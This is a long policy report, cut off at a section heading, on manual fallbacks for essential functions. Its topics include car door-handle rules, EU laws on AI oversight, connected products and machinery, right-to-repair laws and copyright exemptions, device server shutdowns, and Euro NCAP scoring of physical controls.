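In October 2026 Chinese regulators published a further draft. Potter reports in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that the draft would ban outside handles that need power both to slide out and to open the door. Recessed handles could stay if they work mechanically and leave a gap of about 60 by 20 mm for the hand. Makers would have until 1 July 2027 to submit extra safety documents for models already on sale. They could also no longer rely on a touchscreen menu alone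 for exterior lights, wipers and defogging, which would need physical controls. This would extend the idea from getting out of a car to seeing and being seen while driving.

### Europe's draft rule on doors

European regulators share this concern but have no binding rule yet. According to Carscoops, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approves Tesla models for sale in the EU, has called door handles that open in an emergency a key priority. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wants the law to require accessible mechanical releases because failed electronic doors have trapped people during fires or floods. In March, ETSC (2026) warned that a proposed ten-year freeze on safety standards for small electric cars could prevent such a requirement.

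The freeze was part of a package to simplify EU car rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU automotive omnibus* (2026) says the package still had no lead negotiator in the European Parliament in April. On 4 November, three parliamentary committees backed an amended text by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that the text would require doors that people can open mechanically from inside and outside in an emergency. The American bill had dropped the outside release. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, and EU governments must then agree.

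### Three EU laws on AI, connected products and machines

The door rules cover one function and specify one way to perform it by hand. Three EU laws cover far more products, including many that use AI, but describe the required result in more general terms.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the main duties apply | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems and, for supervision, the organisations using them | 2 December 2027 for utilities; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts | Supervision, override, a stop, and resilience to faults |
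| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | 11 December 2027 | Availability of essential and basic functions |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and sellers of machinery | 20 January 2027 | An emergency stop, and no danger when power or network fails |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Another covers AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches help. The entry on utilities concerns supply, so it doesn't cover AI that chooses settings for a single home's thermostat.

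Even within a utility, it is hard to tell which AI systems are high-risk. The Act's introduction describes these safety components as systems that protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the service to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, an AI that monitors for dangerous pressure is high-risk, while one that schedules every pump may not be, although the town depends on it more. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health, so a utility and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the pump scheduler is a safety component.

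Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it. These measures protect well against wrong but plausible commands, but the override they require is for the AI system, not for the pumps it controls. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, which may be achieved through backup plans. A second copy of the AI in another data centre could be enough. Neither article requires a hand control on a pump or staff who can use one.

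The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a manual fallback. Makers of connected products must protect the availability of "essential and basic functions", even after a security incident, if their own risk assessment shows that the duty applies. The Act also treats a maker's server as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The maker of the glass-disc thermostat therefore could not avoid the duty by arguing that only the server had failed.

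But the Act does not define essential and basic functions, so the maker decides first whether heating without the app is one of them. The maker also chooses how to keep these functions available, and a spare server, a stored schedule or a dial could all qualify. Because the law is about cybersecurity, it offers little help when a language model responds wrongly to "a bit warmer", or when the maker shuts down its servers for business reasons. It sets a minimum period for security updates, normally five years, but a thermostat can stay in use for much longer. Cars are outside this law because they have their own approval rules.

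The Machinery Regulation covers pumps, fans and powered gates, but not most household appliances. Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. An interruption of power or of the network connection must not create danger, for example by making the machine start unexpectedly, drop a part it was holding or ignore a stop command. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must allow correction at any time to keep it safe. If makers cannot prevent a machine from trapping somebody inside, they must give that person a way to call for help.

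These rules all require equipment to reach a harmless state, so a ventilation fan that stops safely when its network fails complies with them, even though it leaves people without the air they need. Those people must rely on some other law to make the owner provide ventilation.

### Human alternatives in services

People also depend on services that have no handle or dial, such as a bank's chatbot or a shop's payment terminal. The most ambitious American statement on these was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. Its last principle was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix a problem when the system fails. Under the Blueprint, organisations should maintain accessible fallbacks and train the staff who operate them. The Blueprint was never binding, so nobody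 can enforce it against a company or an agency. President Biden's successor has taken a different approach to AI, and the document is now available only on the archived Biden White House website.

Some narrower rules are binding. Since 19 June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has given customers the right to ask for a human when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, both before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive is mainly meant to ensure that customers get a proper explanation. If the firm's systems are down, its staff may be no more able to use them than the customer is.

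Cash laws protect a way to pay that works without any network. New York City has prohibited most shops from refusing cash since November 2020, with fines of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The law is meant to protect people without bank cards, so a shop may refuse cash if it has a machine that turns notes into a prepaid card free of charge. Such a machine is not a fallback in a power cut. Norway strengthened its rule in October 2024, partly to prepare for power cuts and failures of digital payment. Customers can pay up to 20,000 kroner in cash at staffed shops that take other payments. Because customers can use cash every day, shops have a reason to keep change in the till and staff who can count it, which meets Geer's demand for a manual option in constant use. The rule does not require a shop to open when its tills are not working.

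### Stopping a system and keeping heat on

In a hypothetical town in January 2028, when all three EU laws apply, an AI system controls the heating network's valves as a safety component. One night the AI misreads a pressure sensor and begins to close valves that should stay open. The operator notices and reverses the command, as Article 14 of the AI Act allows. The AI closes the valves again, so she presses the stop button. The system halts in a safe state, and the pumps run down without injuring anyone or damaging the pipes. Although everyone has complied with the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, 9,000 homes are losing heat.

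To restore the heat, somebody has to open the valves and set the pumps without the AI. The utility may well have a panel for that and people who practise on it, either as a precaution or because utility rules require it. The Cyber Resilience Act might help if the cause were an attack, but here it was a bad reading. None of the three laws clearly requires the panel, because they provide good ways for people to stop a system but largely leave it to others to keep the service going.

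The Chinese door standard avoids this gap by specifying the function that must still work, the failures in which it must work, the means of operating it, and the test. A similar rule for home heating, which an inspector could check in an afternoon, could require that one person can hold a room at 18°C using a marked control on the premises, with the AI off and the internet disconnected.

Such a rule would also come too late for devices already in use. The fix for four million Chinese cars was mostly stickers and software, and an old thermostat whose maker has closed its servers may get no fix at all. Nobody has ordered a recall, so the owner can either wait for one or try to get the thermostat working without the servers, if the maker and the law allow it.

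## The case for owners' rights to repair and run their devices

When a thermostat loses its servers, often nothing in the device itself has broken. Advocates of owners' rights argue that a manual fallback lasts only as long as the owner may open, repair and operate the device without the maker's permission. A law can require manufacturers to fit a manual dial, but dials wear out, and a dial wired to a locked controller does only what the maker's software allows.

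In the United States, farmers have pressed this argument hardest, because waiting for an authorised technician to fix a tractor can mean missing a harvest. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) quotes Aaron Lehman, president of the Iowa Farmers Union, who calls it essential "that we be able to have that control over the equipment". Advocates make the same claim for boilers and door locks. Much of the repair movement also wants to cut waste and household bills, and a law written for those purposes may make phone screens much easier to repair without helping anyone restore heat to a house.

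### How a maker keeps control after the sale

Suppose the relay box beside the boiler in the imagined house fails after nine years, and the owner buys a used box of the same model. A heating engineer could once have just connected the wires, but now the thermostat may reject the box because of parts pairing, software that blocks parts the maker has not approved. The thermostat stores the serial number of its original box and, at start-up, compares it with the number on a chip in the connected box. If the numbers differ, the thermostat disables some features or does not work at all until somebody uses the maker's tool to register the new number, which may require the maker's server.

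Makers often let only their own technicians use repair tools and the software that reads fault codes. Without these, an independent engineer who sees a blinking light has to guess whether a sensor or a valve has failed.

A maker can lock a device's firmware, the software stored inside it, by signing each version with a secret key. The device checks the signature with a matching public key before it runs the software. This is a good defence against an intruder's software, but it also stops an owner from loading a program that would let a thermostat keep a schedule offline. If the maker goes out of business and the secret key is lost, nobody can sign another version.

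A manufacturer does not need a lock to stop owners from repairing a function that depends on a server, because the program that performs it was never in the device. Owners cannot fix that function by opening the device. AI control layers that need a data centre, such as Amazon's new assistant, make this problem more common.

Section 1201, which Congress added to US copyright law in 1998, is a further barrier. It prohibits people from breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so an owner who bypasses the signature check on their own thermostat can break the law without copying anything, unless an exemption covers them.

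### What still worked after four shutdowns

Several makers have closed the servers behind home devices for good. What people could still do by hand varied a lot.

| Product | What happened | What stopped | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub | Nest, which had bought Revolv, closed the service in May 2016 | The hub and its app | Use the ordinary switches and keys of the lamps and locks that the hub had controlled |
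| Insteon lighting and sensors | The company's servers went dark without warning in April 2022 | The app, remote control and voice control | Use the wall switches, including those linked to other lamps by radio or house wiring |
| Belkin Wemo plugs and switches | Belkin closed the app and servers on 31 January 2026 | App, remote and voice control on most models | Press the button on the device, or use Apple's Home app if they had already connected it |
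| Nest thermostats from 2011 to 2014 | Google ended support in October 2025 | App, remote control and the link to smoke alarms | Set the temperature at the wall |

The Revolv hub, which had cost about $300, fared worst because it could do nothing without its server. The lamps and locks kept working because other companies had given them their own controls. In all four cases, owners kept only the functions built into the equipment before the sale, and repair laws played no part. The hypothetical thermostat with a blank glass disc would have left its owner with no working controls.

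Owners won back some of what they had lost. Insteon's hub could take commands over the home network, so people who ran their own control software, such as the free program Home Assistant, kept their automations. A group of customers then bought the company and restarted its servers within two months. After Google's withdrawal, the programmer Cody Kociemba released replacement software that connects the oldest Nest models to a different server. These rescues needed unusual skill or money, and the Nest one also relied on a weakness in the device's software lock.

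### The remedies advocates want

A local interface is the remedy closest to a manual fallback. The maker publishes the commands the device accepts over the home network or a cable, so any suitable program or wall switch can operate it. A household can use the interface from the first day and does not have to rely on the maker's goodwill when support ends. If the commands travel over Wi-Fi, the household still needs a working router.

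Advocates also want makers to release the firmware, or the keys to it, when support ends. This would remove the signature lock when nobody else will write updates. If the maker published the secret key, though, a criminal could sign malicious software that every remaining device would trust. It would be safer to issue a final update that lets someone at the device install other software by holding down a button. If a function ran on a server, the maker would also have to release the server program, or at least describe it well enough for others to replace it. A company that relies on a language model rented from another firm may have no right to release that model.

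Owners can use spare parts, manuals and diagnostic tools to maintain physical fallback controls, for example by replacing a corroded button on a relay box. If the maker uses software to block unapproved replacement parts, a practice called parts pairing, these resources help only if the maker must also let the new part work.

The mildest remedy is to tell buyers how long support will last.

### What buyers can find out about support

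Shoppers now seldom learn how long a connected device will receive software support. In September and October 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, searched for this information as a buyer might for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). They chose 184 connected products in 64 categories, including thermostats, door locks, smoke detectors and medical alert systems. They spent up to three minutes on the maker's web page for each product, then up to three minutes on a Google search, looking for the length of support or its end date.

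Researchers found no support period on 163 of 184 product pages (88.6%). They found no answer on Google for 124 products (67.4%). The searches turned up support periods for 43 products whose own pages lacked them, so the two methods together found an answer for 64 products and none for 120 (65%). Some of the answers were poor. One page promised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary reported three to six months of updates, but that figure was the battery life.

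The staff did not open manuals, warranties or terms of use, so the figures may undercount the makers that publish a date. For 30 of the 43 products, the information was on another page of the maker's website. But a buyer in a shop is unlikely to search longer than the staff did, so the result supports the claim that people cannot see a missing fallback when they pay. The study covered only the length of support, not what each product could do afterwards.

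FTC staff also warned that failing to disclose when a device's software will stop working may break existing law. Sellers must show buyers the written warranty on products costing more than $15, and a maker who implies that a device will last may deceive customers by withholding that date.

### Bills on the end of support

Four American groups, including Consumer Reports and the repair campaigners US PIRG, want the law to make manufacturers disclose how long they will provide the support and security updates that a product needs to work securely. Two New York bills, A.10132 and S.8507, follow the groups' proposal, Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025).

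A stronger California bill, SB 898, would have required at least five years of support, banned makers from shortening the support period they had announced, and required notices to owners as the end approached. A company that leased out a device would have had to replace it at no extra cost after support ended, if a comparable one was reasonably available. The state Senate passed the bill, but an Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026). In Massachusetts, a Senate bill on connected devices went to the budget committee in July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026). The House version went into a study order in August, which usually ends a bill's progress in that state.

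A support date would not tell the buyer of a thermostat whether its dial will still work after the server shuts down. But SB 898 might have led makers to improve dials, because it covered only products that need an internet connection for ordinary use. A maker could have avoided its requirements by selling a device that worked well offline.

### The EU repair directive

EU countries have had to apply Directive 2024/1799 since 31 July 2026. It obliges manufacturers to repair certain products within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee expires. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair without "legitimate and objective" reasons, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. This restriction is relevant to parts pairing. Buyers of any consumer product who choose repair over replacement under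 the guarantee also get an extra year of cover.

The EU directive's duty to repair applies only to products listed in its Annex II, including washing machines, dishwashers, fridges, vacuum cleaners, phones and tablets. Products are added once other EU rules set requirements for their spare parts, disassembly or repair information. Right to Repair Europe's *The Right to Repair Directive* warns against reading the duty as a right to repair for every broken product, and adds that nobody yet knows whether prices will be "reasonable" in practice.

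Heating is an essential function, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/74* (2026) added domestic local space heaters, which warm the room they stand in, to the list from 31 July 2026. Their makers must supply certain spare parts for at least ten years after the last unit of a model goes on the market. The underlying technical regulation also covers heater controls sold separately, but the new entry in Annex II includes only the heaters. Central-heating boilers, their thermostats and smart locks are not on the list.

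Even for a listed product, the directive is poorly suited to server shutdowns. It covers goods with a defect, and a manufacturer could argue that closing a heater's server doesn't make the heater defective. A court might disagree if the heater no longer works as advertised on its box. Even then, the owner can't get a repair from a manufacturer that has gone out of business.

### American state laws

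Repair laws in the United States vary by state. In August 2026, Techdirt counted eight states that had passed one, and more than 50 bills in 22 states that year. Its list leaves out Connecticut, whose law took effect in July, and Kansas, which passed one in 2026.

For manual fallback, what state right-to-repair laws exclude matters more than how many states have passed them. New York's law excludes home appliances, and California's excludes alarm systems. Massachusetts has a law covering cars. Colorado has passed laws on powered wheelchairs (2022), farm machinery (2023) and most electronics (2024). Its 2024 law also covers heating and air-conditioning equipment, which takes Colorado further than any other state on buildings. Oregon passed the first American restriction on parts pairing in 2024, and Colorado's 2024 law also includes one.

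Texas has a weaker law, in force since 1 September 2026, that covers consumer electronics with a wholesale price of at least $50 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Texas repair law expands access to electronics parts and tools*). Manufacturers have up to a year after a device first goes on sale in Texas to make parts, tools and documentation available. They may also require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part or tool works, according to *Right to Repair in 2026*, a guide for repair shops (Tech Care Association, 2026). This makes the law much less useful to anyone who wants a fallback, because a relay box that needs approval from the maker's server is useless once that server has closed.

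The Kansas law applies only to equipment made for sale there from July 2027, so it does not cover devices already installed. In Connecticut, a shop that the maker has not authorised must tell the customer so in writing before it starts work. The Tech Care Association advises its members to check which parts they can order before they promise a repair, because a law does not guarantee that parts are available.

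Enforcement has hardly begun. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the attorney general can act against a manufacturer. In August 2026, Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with repair technicians, filed the first lawsuits under Colorado's right-to-repair law, against Toast, Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design for allegedly withholding parts, manuals and software. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that no state had enforced its law before then. The cases concern payment terminals and cameras, but heating manufacturers would learn from a ruling how seriously to take the same statute.

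### Exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks

State repair laws do not lift the federal ban in Section 1201. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which uses to exempt from the ban. The current list, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, lets people break a lock on a consumer device when diagnosis, maintenance or repair requires it. It defines repair as restoring the device to its original specifications or to later versions of them authorised for that device.

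This definition limits what an owner can do about a missing fallback. Someone who restores remote control to a thermostat that has lost it is probably repairing it. Someone who adds an offline schedule to a thermostat that never had one is probably modifying it, which the exemption does not cover. The class proposed in 2021 originally included modification, according to IP Update's *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*, but the adopted rule for consumer devices left it out. The exemption for cars, boats and tractors does cover "lawful modification". Another exemption lets people run software of their choice on a voice assistant, so an owner may legally replace the AI in a kitchen speaker but not in the thermostat it controls.

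Another weakness of the exemptions is that they let owners break a lock themselves but cannot lift the separate ban on trafficking in tools and services for doing it. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Parallax's *Primer* that the exemption process therefore cannot create a market for those tools and services. Most people would need that market because they cannot defeat a signature check themselves.

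The exemptions expire in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews them. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office said it would recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must make their case again. The Office is also considering proposals for new or wider repair exemptions, and comments run until March 2027.

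### A right that works in weeks

Repair takes time, and some essential functions fail faster than anyone can repair them. A driver in a burning car cannot order a part. For heat the answer depends on the house and the weather. Suppose the boiler controller dies when it is 21°C indoors and −5°C outside, and that the house has a time constant of 40 hours, meaning that the gap between the two temperatures falls by 63% in that time. After *t* hours without heat, the indoor temperature is

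−5 + 26 × e^(−*t*/40).

The house reaches 16°C after about eight and a half hours, 10°C after 22 hours and 0°C after 66. These figures are invented and ignore heat from sunshine and cooking, but their order of magnitude is realistic. If a replacement part takes three days to arrive, the pipes may freeze first. An engineer with the part in the van could prevent that, and so could an owner who was able to press a button straight away.

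A right to repair is much more useful when owners have warning. Belkin announced the end of Wemo about six months ahead, which gave careful owners time to connect their plugs to other software or replace them. The right also helps when failures last a long time. A wheelchair user who must wait for an authorised technician may be stuck at home for weeks, and a local repairer with access to parts could shorten that to days.

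Advocates can also answer that owners may use their rights before anything fails. An owner who is allowed to open the heating controls can have an engineer fit a plain thermostat beside the smart one, with a changeover switch, as a fallback that works in seconds. But few people will think of this, and those who do are likely to be the ones who would have noticed before buying that a device had no manual control.

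An owner's right also doesn't help people who depend on somebody else's equipment. A tenant usually isn't allowed to rewire the landlord's boiler. Only the landlord has that right, and he has little reason to use it if he isn't the one left without heat. A legal requirement would help the tenant more.

### Safety, security and emissions

Manufacturers object first that amateurs will hurt themselves or other people. A bad repair to a gas boiler can fill a house with carbon monoxide. Advocates reply that many countries already restrict gas work to qualified fitters, and that a right to repair would give those fitters manuals and parts while keeping the restriction. This answers most of the objection for boilers, but less of it for products that anyone may legally open. A right to repair could also still allow locks on a few safety interlocks, such as the one that stops gas flowing without a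 flame.

Medical devices are the hardest case. Their makers told the Copyright Office that independent repair could endanger patients, create security risks and interfere with their own regulatory duties, according to TechNation. The Office recommended the exemption anyway, and will now hear opponents again. A hospital that cannot repair a ventilator during an emergency also faces a safety risk, so the risks of allowing independent repair have to be weighed against the risks of preventing it.

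Signature checks keep malicious software out, and burglars could exploit an easy way to unlock a front-door lock's firmware. But once updates stop, the checks also block people who could fix the firmware's flaws. In the New York State Senate's *Senator Fahy Announces New Bill to Shine Light on Hidden Threat*, Senator Patricia Fahy, the sponsor of S.8507, points to more than two million unsupported devices that are still active and vulnerable. The repair advocate Kyle Wiens told The Parallax that somebody needs to take control of such devices, "root it and patch it". Most owners never will, so releasing firmware would protect only the minority of devices that hobbyists or repair firms look after. Requiring a person to hold down a button inside the house to unlock the firmware would keep remote attackers from unlocking it.

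Emissions are a concern mainly for vehicles. Some owners of diesel trucks have used access to the engine software to switch off pollution controls. The copyright exemption for vehicles is expressly not a defence against the rules of the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Transportation. A farmer may break the software lock to replace a sensor, but commits an offence by disabling the exhaust filter. Manufacturers can fairly answer that a lock prevents tampering, while a fine reaches only those who get caught. But the lock also obstructs every farmer who has a genuine fault to fix, and inspectors can test exhaust without controlling who does the repairs.

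The remaining objection is cost. Makers would have to stock parts for a decade, document interfaces that few customers use, and prepare a final software release for products that no longer earn anything. They can also argue that buyers who want switches and thermostats that work without a server can already find them in shops.

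## The case for leaving fallbacks to makers and buyers

People who would leave the choice to makers and buyers see little need for a law requiring manual fallbacks in a wide range of ordinary products, since shops still sell thermostats with dials. They can still accept strict rules for fire exits.

### The argument against a general mandate

Most connected devices do nothing essential. If a lamp or a robot vacuum cleaner stops responding, people are annoyed but safe. A law limited to essential functions would leave such products out, but its opponents can fairly expect the list of covered products to grow. An official who leaves a product off the list risks blame if somebody gets hurt, but is unlikely to be blamed for raising prices by requiring manual controls that people don't use.

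Physical controls were disappearing from cars because they cost makers money, according to The Drive's *Good News*. Cost also affected safety ratings at Dacia, a budget car brand. TechRadar reports that Dacia's cars scored below average because they lacked driver aids that would have made them more expensive, and that Denis Le Vot, then head of Dacia, knew most of his customers switched those aids off.

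Suppose 1,000 households buy a thermostat, and a manual dial adds $10 to the price. For 200 of them, who have no other heating, the dial is worth $30. The other 800 have a wood stove and value the dial at $2. A law requiring a dial on every thermostat costs $10,000 and provides $7,600 of value. If buyers can choose, the 200 without other heating pay $2,000 for dials worth $6,000, a gain of $4,000.

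Free choice does better in this invented example because every buyer knows what the dial is worth. Now suppose that 400 of the stoves have not worked for years without their owners knowing, so the dial is worth $30 to them too. The law then gains $8,800, while free choice still gains only $4,000. But a label that alerted those 400 owners would gain $12,000, more than either, because people with a good stove could still save their money. Much of the disagreement is about whether buyers can learn in time what a fallback is worth to them.

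Extra controls can also add hazards. Burglars can pick a lock that has a keyhole. A child in the back of a car can use a mechanical release to open the door on a motorway, unless somebody has set the child lock.

Rules can also keep designs from changing. If a vehicle-safety rule takes 15 years to write, engineers may have found a better latch by the time it arrives. Wording like the "plain English commands" in the Massachusetts smoke-control rule can outlast the technology its drafters had in mind.

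Makers also risk losing customers if they leave them with devices that don't work. After a cloud outage disabled the smart beds, their maker quickly gave owners a way to use them offline. The risk seems smaller for a large company, though. Nest switched off the Revolv hub in 2016, and Google still sells Nest thermostats.

### Pressure without a mandate

People who hold this view would rather put pressure on makers through labels, voluntary standards, warranties, liability and safety ratings. A voluntary standard could define the test a device must pass to carry a "works without internet" label. A warranty could promise that a device's manual dial will work for ten years, even if the maker's servers are shut down. Such a warranty would cost a maker of sturdy dials much less than a maker of flimsy ones.

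Liability makes a company pay for injuries that a better design would have prevented. It lets the people who know the product best choose the design, but it works mainly for severe injuries with a clear cause. CarExpert reports that deaths in Tesla cars have led to lawsuits in the United States. Few people would sue over a cold night when the heating fails. A bankrupt maker also can't pay a judgment or honour a warranty.

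Car safety ratings offer a test of this approach, because two rating programmes began scoring physical controls in 2026. Euro NCAP is an independent European organisation that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. ANCAP, its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, uses broadly the same tests, according to CarsGuide. Neither organisation can stop a car from going on sale, and ANCAP has described its job as encouraging companies to build, and consumers to buy, the safest vehicles possible.

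### Points for buttons

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to five points for a car's controls. The kind of control that earns points depends on how urgently a driver may need it.

| Function | Control that earns the points |
|---|---|
| Indicators, horn, hazard lights, gear selector, emergency call | Physical control only |
| Wipers, full beam, setting the cruise-control speed | Physical control only, except for a wiper's automatic mode |
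| Front demister, cabin temperature, windows, door locks | Physical control or a touch area that is always available |
| Dipped headlights, seat heating | Either of these, or a menu of at most two steps |
| Choosing a destination, calling a contact | Voice command, with a dedicated voice button and another way to do the task |

Under Euro NCAP's rules, a physical control must move when pressed, and drivers must be able to find it by feel. On a screen, each touch area must normally measure at least 10 by 10 mm, with 4 mm between areas. Points are awarded by group, so a car whose rear wiper works only from a menu loses the half point for all vision controls. Makers can propose a control without moving parts if it gives the same feedback and works for drivers with cold, wet or gloved fingers. This partly addresses the worry that rules freeze designs, because Euro NCAP's staff can approve a new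 idea without waiting for a legislature.

The reason for these points is drivers' attention. In a 2022 test by the Swedish magazine Vi Bilägare, four simple tasks took 10 seconds in a 2005 Volvo and 44.9 seconds in an MG with a large touchscreen, according to CarGurus. CarGurus also describes a 2025 study by the University of Washington and Toyota Research Institute, in which drivers drifted from side to side in their lane 42% more often while using a touchscreen. Jervis (2026) reports in *They're annoying, but car touchscreen controls won't be banned* that Euro NCAP does not count climate and audio controls as "time critical".

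A control that keeps a driver's eyes on the road is not necessarily a manual fallback. The wiper stalk may send its signal through the same computer as the screen, and the protocol includes no test of the wipers with that computer switched off. ANCAP's public advice, as reported by the motoring organisation NRMA, is even looser. It allows makers either to fit physical buttons for the horn, indicators, hazard lights, wipers and headlights or to permanently reserve part of the central screen for them, even though that part freezes if the screen does.

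The rule on voice commands comes closer to a fallback. A maker can earn points for letting drivers speak a destination only if drivers can also enter it another way. If a language model gets the address wrong, the driver can still type it.

### Points for doors

Car door tests do measure a fallback. Under Euro NCAP's *Rescue & Extrication Test and Assessment Protocol* (2026), side doors that open can earn a car nine of the 100 post-crash points.

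Three of the nine points are for getting out without power. Testers lock an undamaged car, disconnect its low-voltage supply and wait two minutes. The doors must then open from inside by a method that is "easy and obvious". Euro NCAP rejects cable loops, handles hidden under an armrest, releases behind a removable cover and anything that needs a tool. Kevin Clouse's Tesla had no mechanical release in the rear, so it would presumably have lost these points.

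Another four points are for opening the doors from outside after a crash. Retracting handles must have extended, or rescuers must be able to grip them without tools. Testers then pull with a force of up to 750 newtons, about the weight of a 76 kg object. The Chinese door standard sets no such limit on the effort a rescuer needs.

For the last two points, testers disconnect the power supply after a frontal crash test, wait five minutes and try to open a remaining passenger door from outside. A maker cannot pass by directing rescuers to a cable in the boot or telling them to bring a spare battery. Cars with conventional mechanical handles get these two points automatically.

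Euro NCAP gives makers more choice about how people escape from a sinking car. It awards three points if an electric window still works for at least two minutes after the car enters the water, or one point for a tool that breaks the glass. The tool earns nothing if the side windows are laminated. The higher score for the window suggests that Euro NCAP does not treat a manual method as better in itself.

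### What carmakers changed

Several carmakers have brought buttons back. Mercedes began to retreat from its all-digital interior after customers complained about touch-sensitive steering-wheel controls and having to use a screen for volume and climate, according to RAA's *Why buttons are back* (2026). Haghani reports in *Yes, those big touchscreens in cars are dangerous* that Volkswagen and Hyundai have responded to both the ratings and pressure from buyers. In *New ANCAP Rules Target Nagging Beeps, Buttons and Door Handles* (2026), Zurvas describes a Polestar concept car with eight physical controls below the screen, which owners can change between rocker switches and knobs.

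Euro NCAP's first scores for controls vary widely. Auto24's *Чому Euro NCAP почав жорстко карати за сенсорні екрани в авто* (2026) reports 100% for the BMW iX3 and 90% for the Audi Q7, after Audi restored buttons and switches. iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026) reports the top mark for the Q7. Durán's *El Audi Q7 logra un 100% en el nuevo sistema* (2026) reports that the Q7 also earned 100% for safety after a crash. Auto24 lists the XPENG X9, Zeekr 7GT and Aion UT at 20% and the Leapmotor B05 at zero. Scores also vary among Chinese cars, although Auto24 describes a wide gap between European and Chinese makers. The Geely E2 scored 80%, and Geely is Zeekr's parent company.

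The X9 got five stars with its 20% score, although Haghani had expected the programmes to require physical controls for their highest rating. The iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, the first two cars that Euro NCAP tested under the 2026 rules, also got five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. A buyer who compares only the stars cannot tell that one of these two scored five times as high as the other for its controls.

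Controls account for five of the 100 points for safe driving, and in 2026 a car needs only 60 points for five stars, according to Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*. A maker that scores 20% for controls loses four points and saves the cost of the switches.

The effect of ratings is also hard to separate from the effects of complaints and coming laws. The Irish Times' *Touchscreen controls in cars are out, and physical buttons are back* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities will require physical buttons for all essential functions. A company that sells the same interior in China and Germany may be restoring buttons with that rule in mind. But Mercedes was already responding to its customers at the start of 2026, before any such rule applied, so buyers clearly have some influence.

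### What buyers notice

Drivers use the wipers and volume control all the time, so they find out within a week if these are awkward, then complain to the dealer or buy another make. Almost nobody tests a door release with the power off, so makers hear little about bad ones until there is a crash or, as in China, a recall.

Ratings can make up for some of what buyers don't know about fallbacks, if the people who design the ratings think to include them. The Tesla Model 3 and Model Y have five ANCAP stars, CarExpert notes. But before 2026 ANCAP checked only whether doors opened from outside, according to carsales, so a top rating did not measure whether people could get out of a car that had lost power.

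An owner may use a thermostat's dial every day without learning whether it depends on a server. Many Amazon customers have taken up its cloud-based assistant since the company withdrew local voice processing. They may not value local control, or they may never have known they had it. Sales figures cannot distinguish the two, and there is little good evidence of what people would pay for local control. FTC staff had trouble finding out how long devices would be supported, so ignorance is a plausible explanation.

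A rating for home devices would also have to influence buyers who spend far less time choosing a thermostat than a car. It could at least avoid the weakness in the car scores by requiring a fallback for a top rating, instead of making it worth a few points among many. Car raters already set a similar condition for injuries. According to NRMA, the 2026 rules limit a car to four stars if any vital part of the body gets a red result.

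### People who did not choose

Even a well-designed rating leaves the decision with the maker. Dacia went on selling cars with below-average scores to people who wanted a low price. That may be a reasonable choice for the buyer, but a child in the back seat and a firefighter outside the car had no say in it. Tenants don't choose their landlord's boiler either. They might avoid a flat with bad heating controls if they knew about them, but where few flats are vacant, they may have to accept one.

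Lawsuits and lost sales also come after the harm. They may lead a company to fit a better release in its next model, but they cannot help the people whose deaths revealed the fault. Ratings can take effect earlier, though not always sooner than government rules. ANCAP revises its tests every three years, while China prepared its door-handle standard in about eight months.

ANCAP's chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, has asked for a law on door handles. According to CarExpert, she told ABC Radio Melbourne that the Australian government had an opportunity to "sweep up and stop this from happening", and that she would not want regulation to lag behind other countries. Australian rules already require that doors open from inside and that safety systems do not rely solely on electricity, and the government is working on further rules through the United Nations. Hoorweg's view carries weight because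 she runs the kind of scheme that opponents of a mandate prefer. But her request was about doors, and CarsGuide reports that she intends to keep to the normal three-year review for touchscreens.

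## The case for automatic fallback instead of human control

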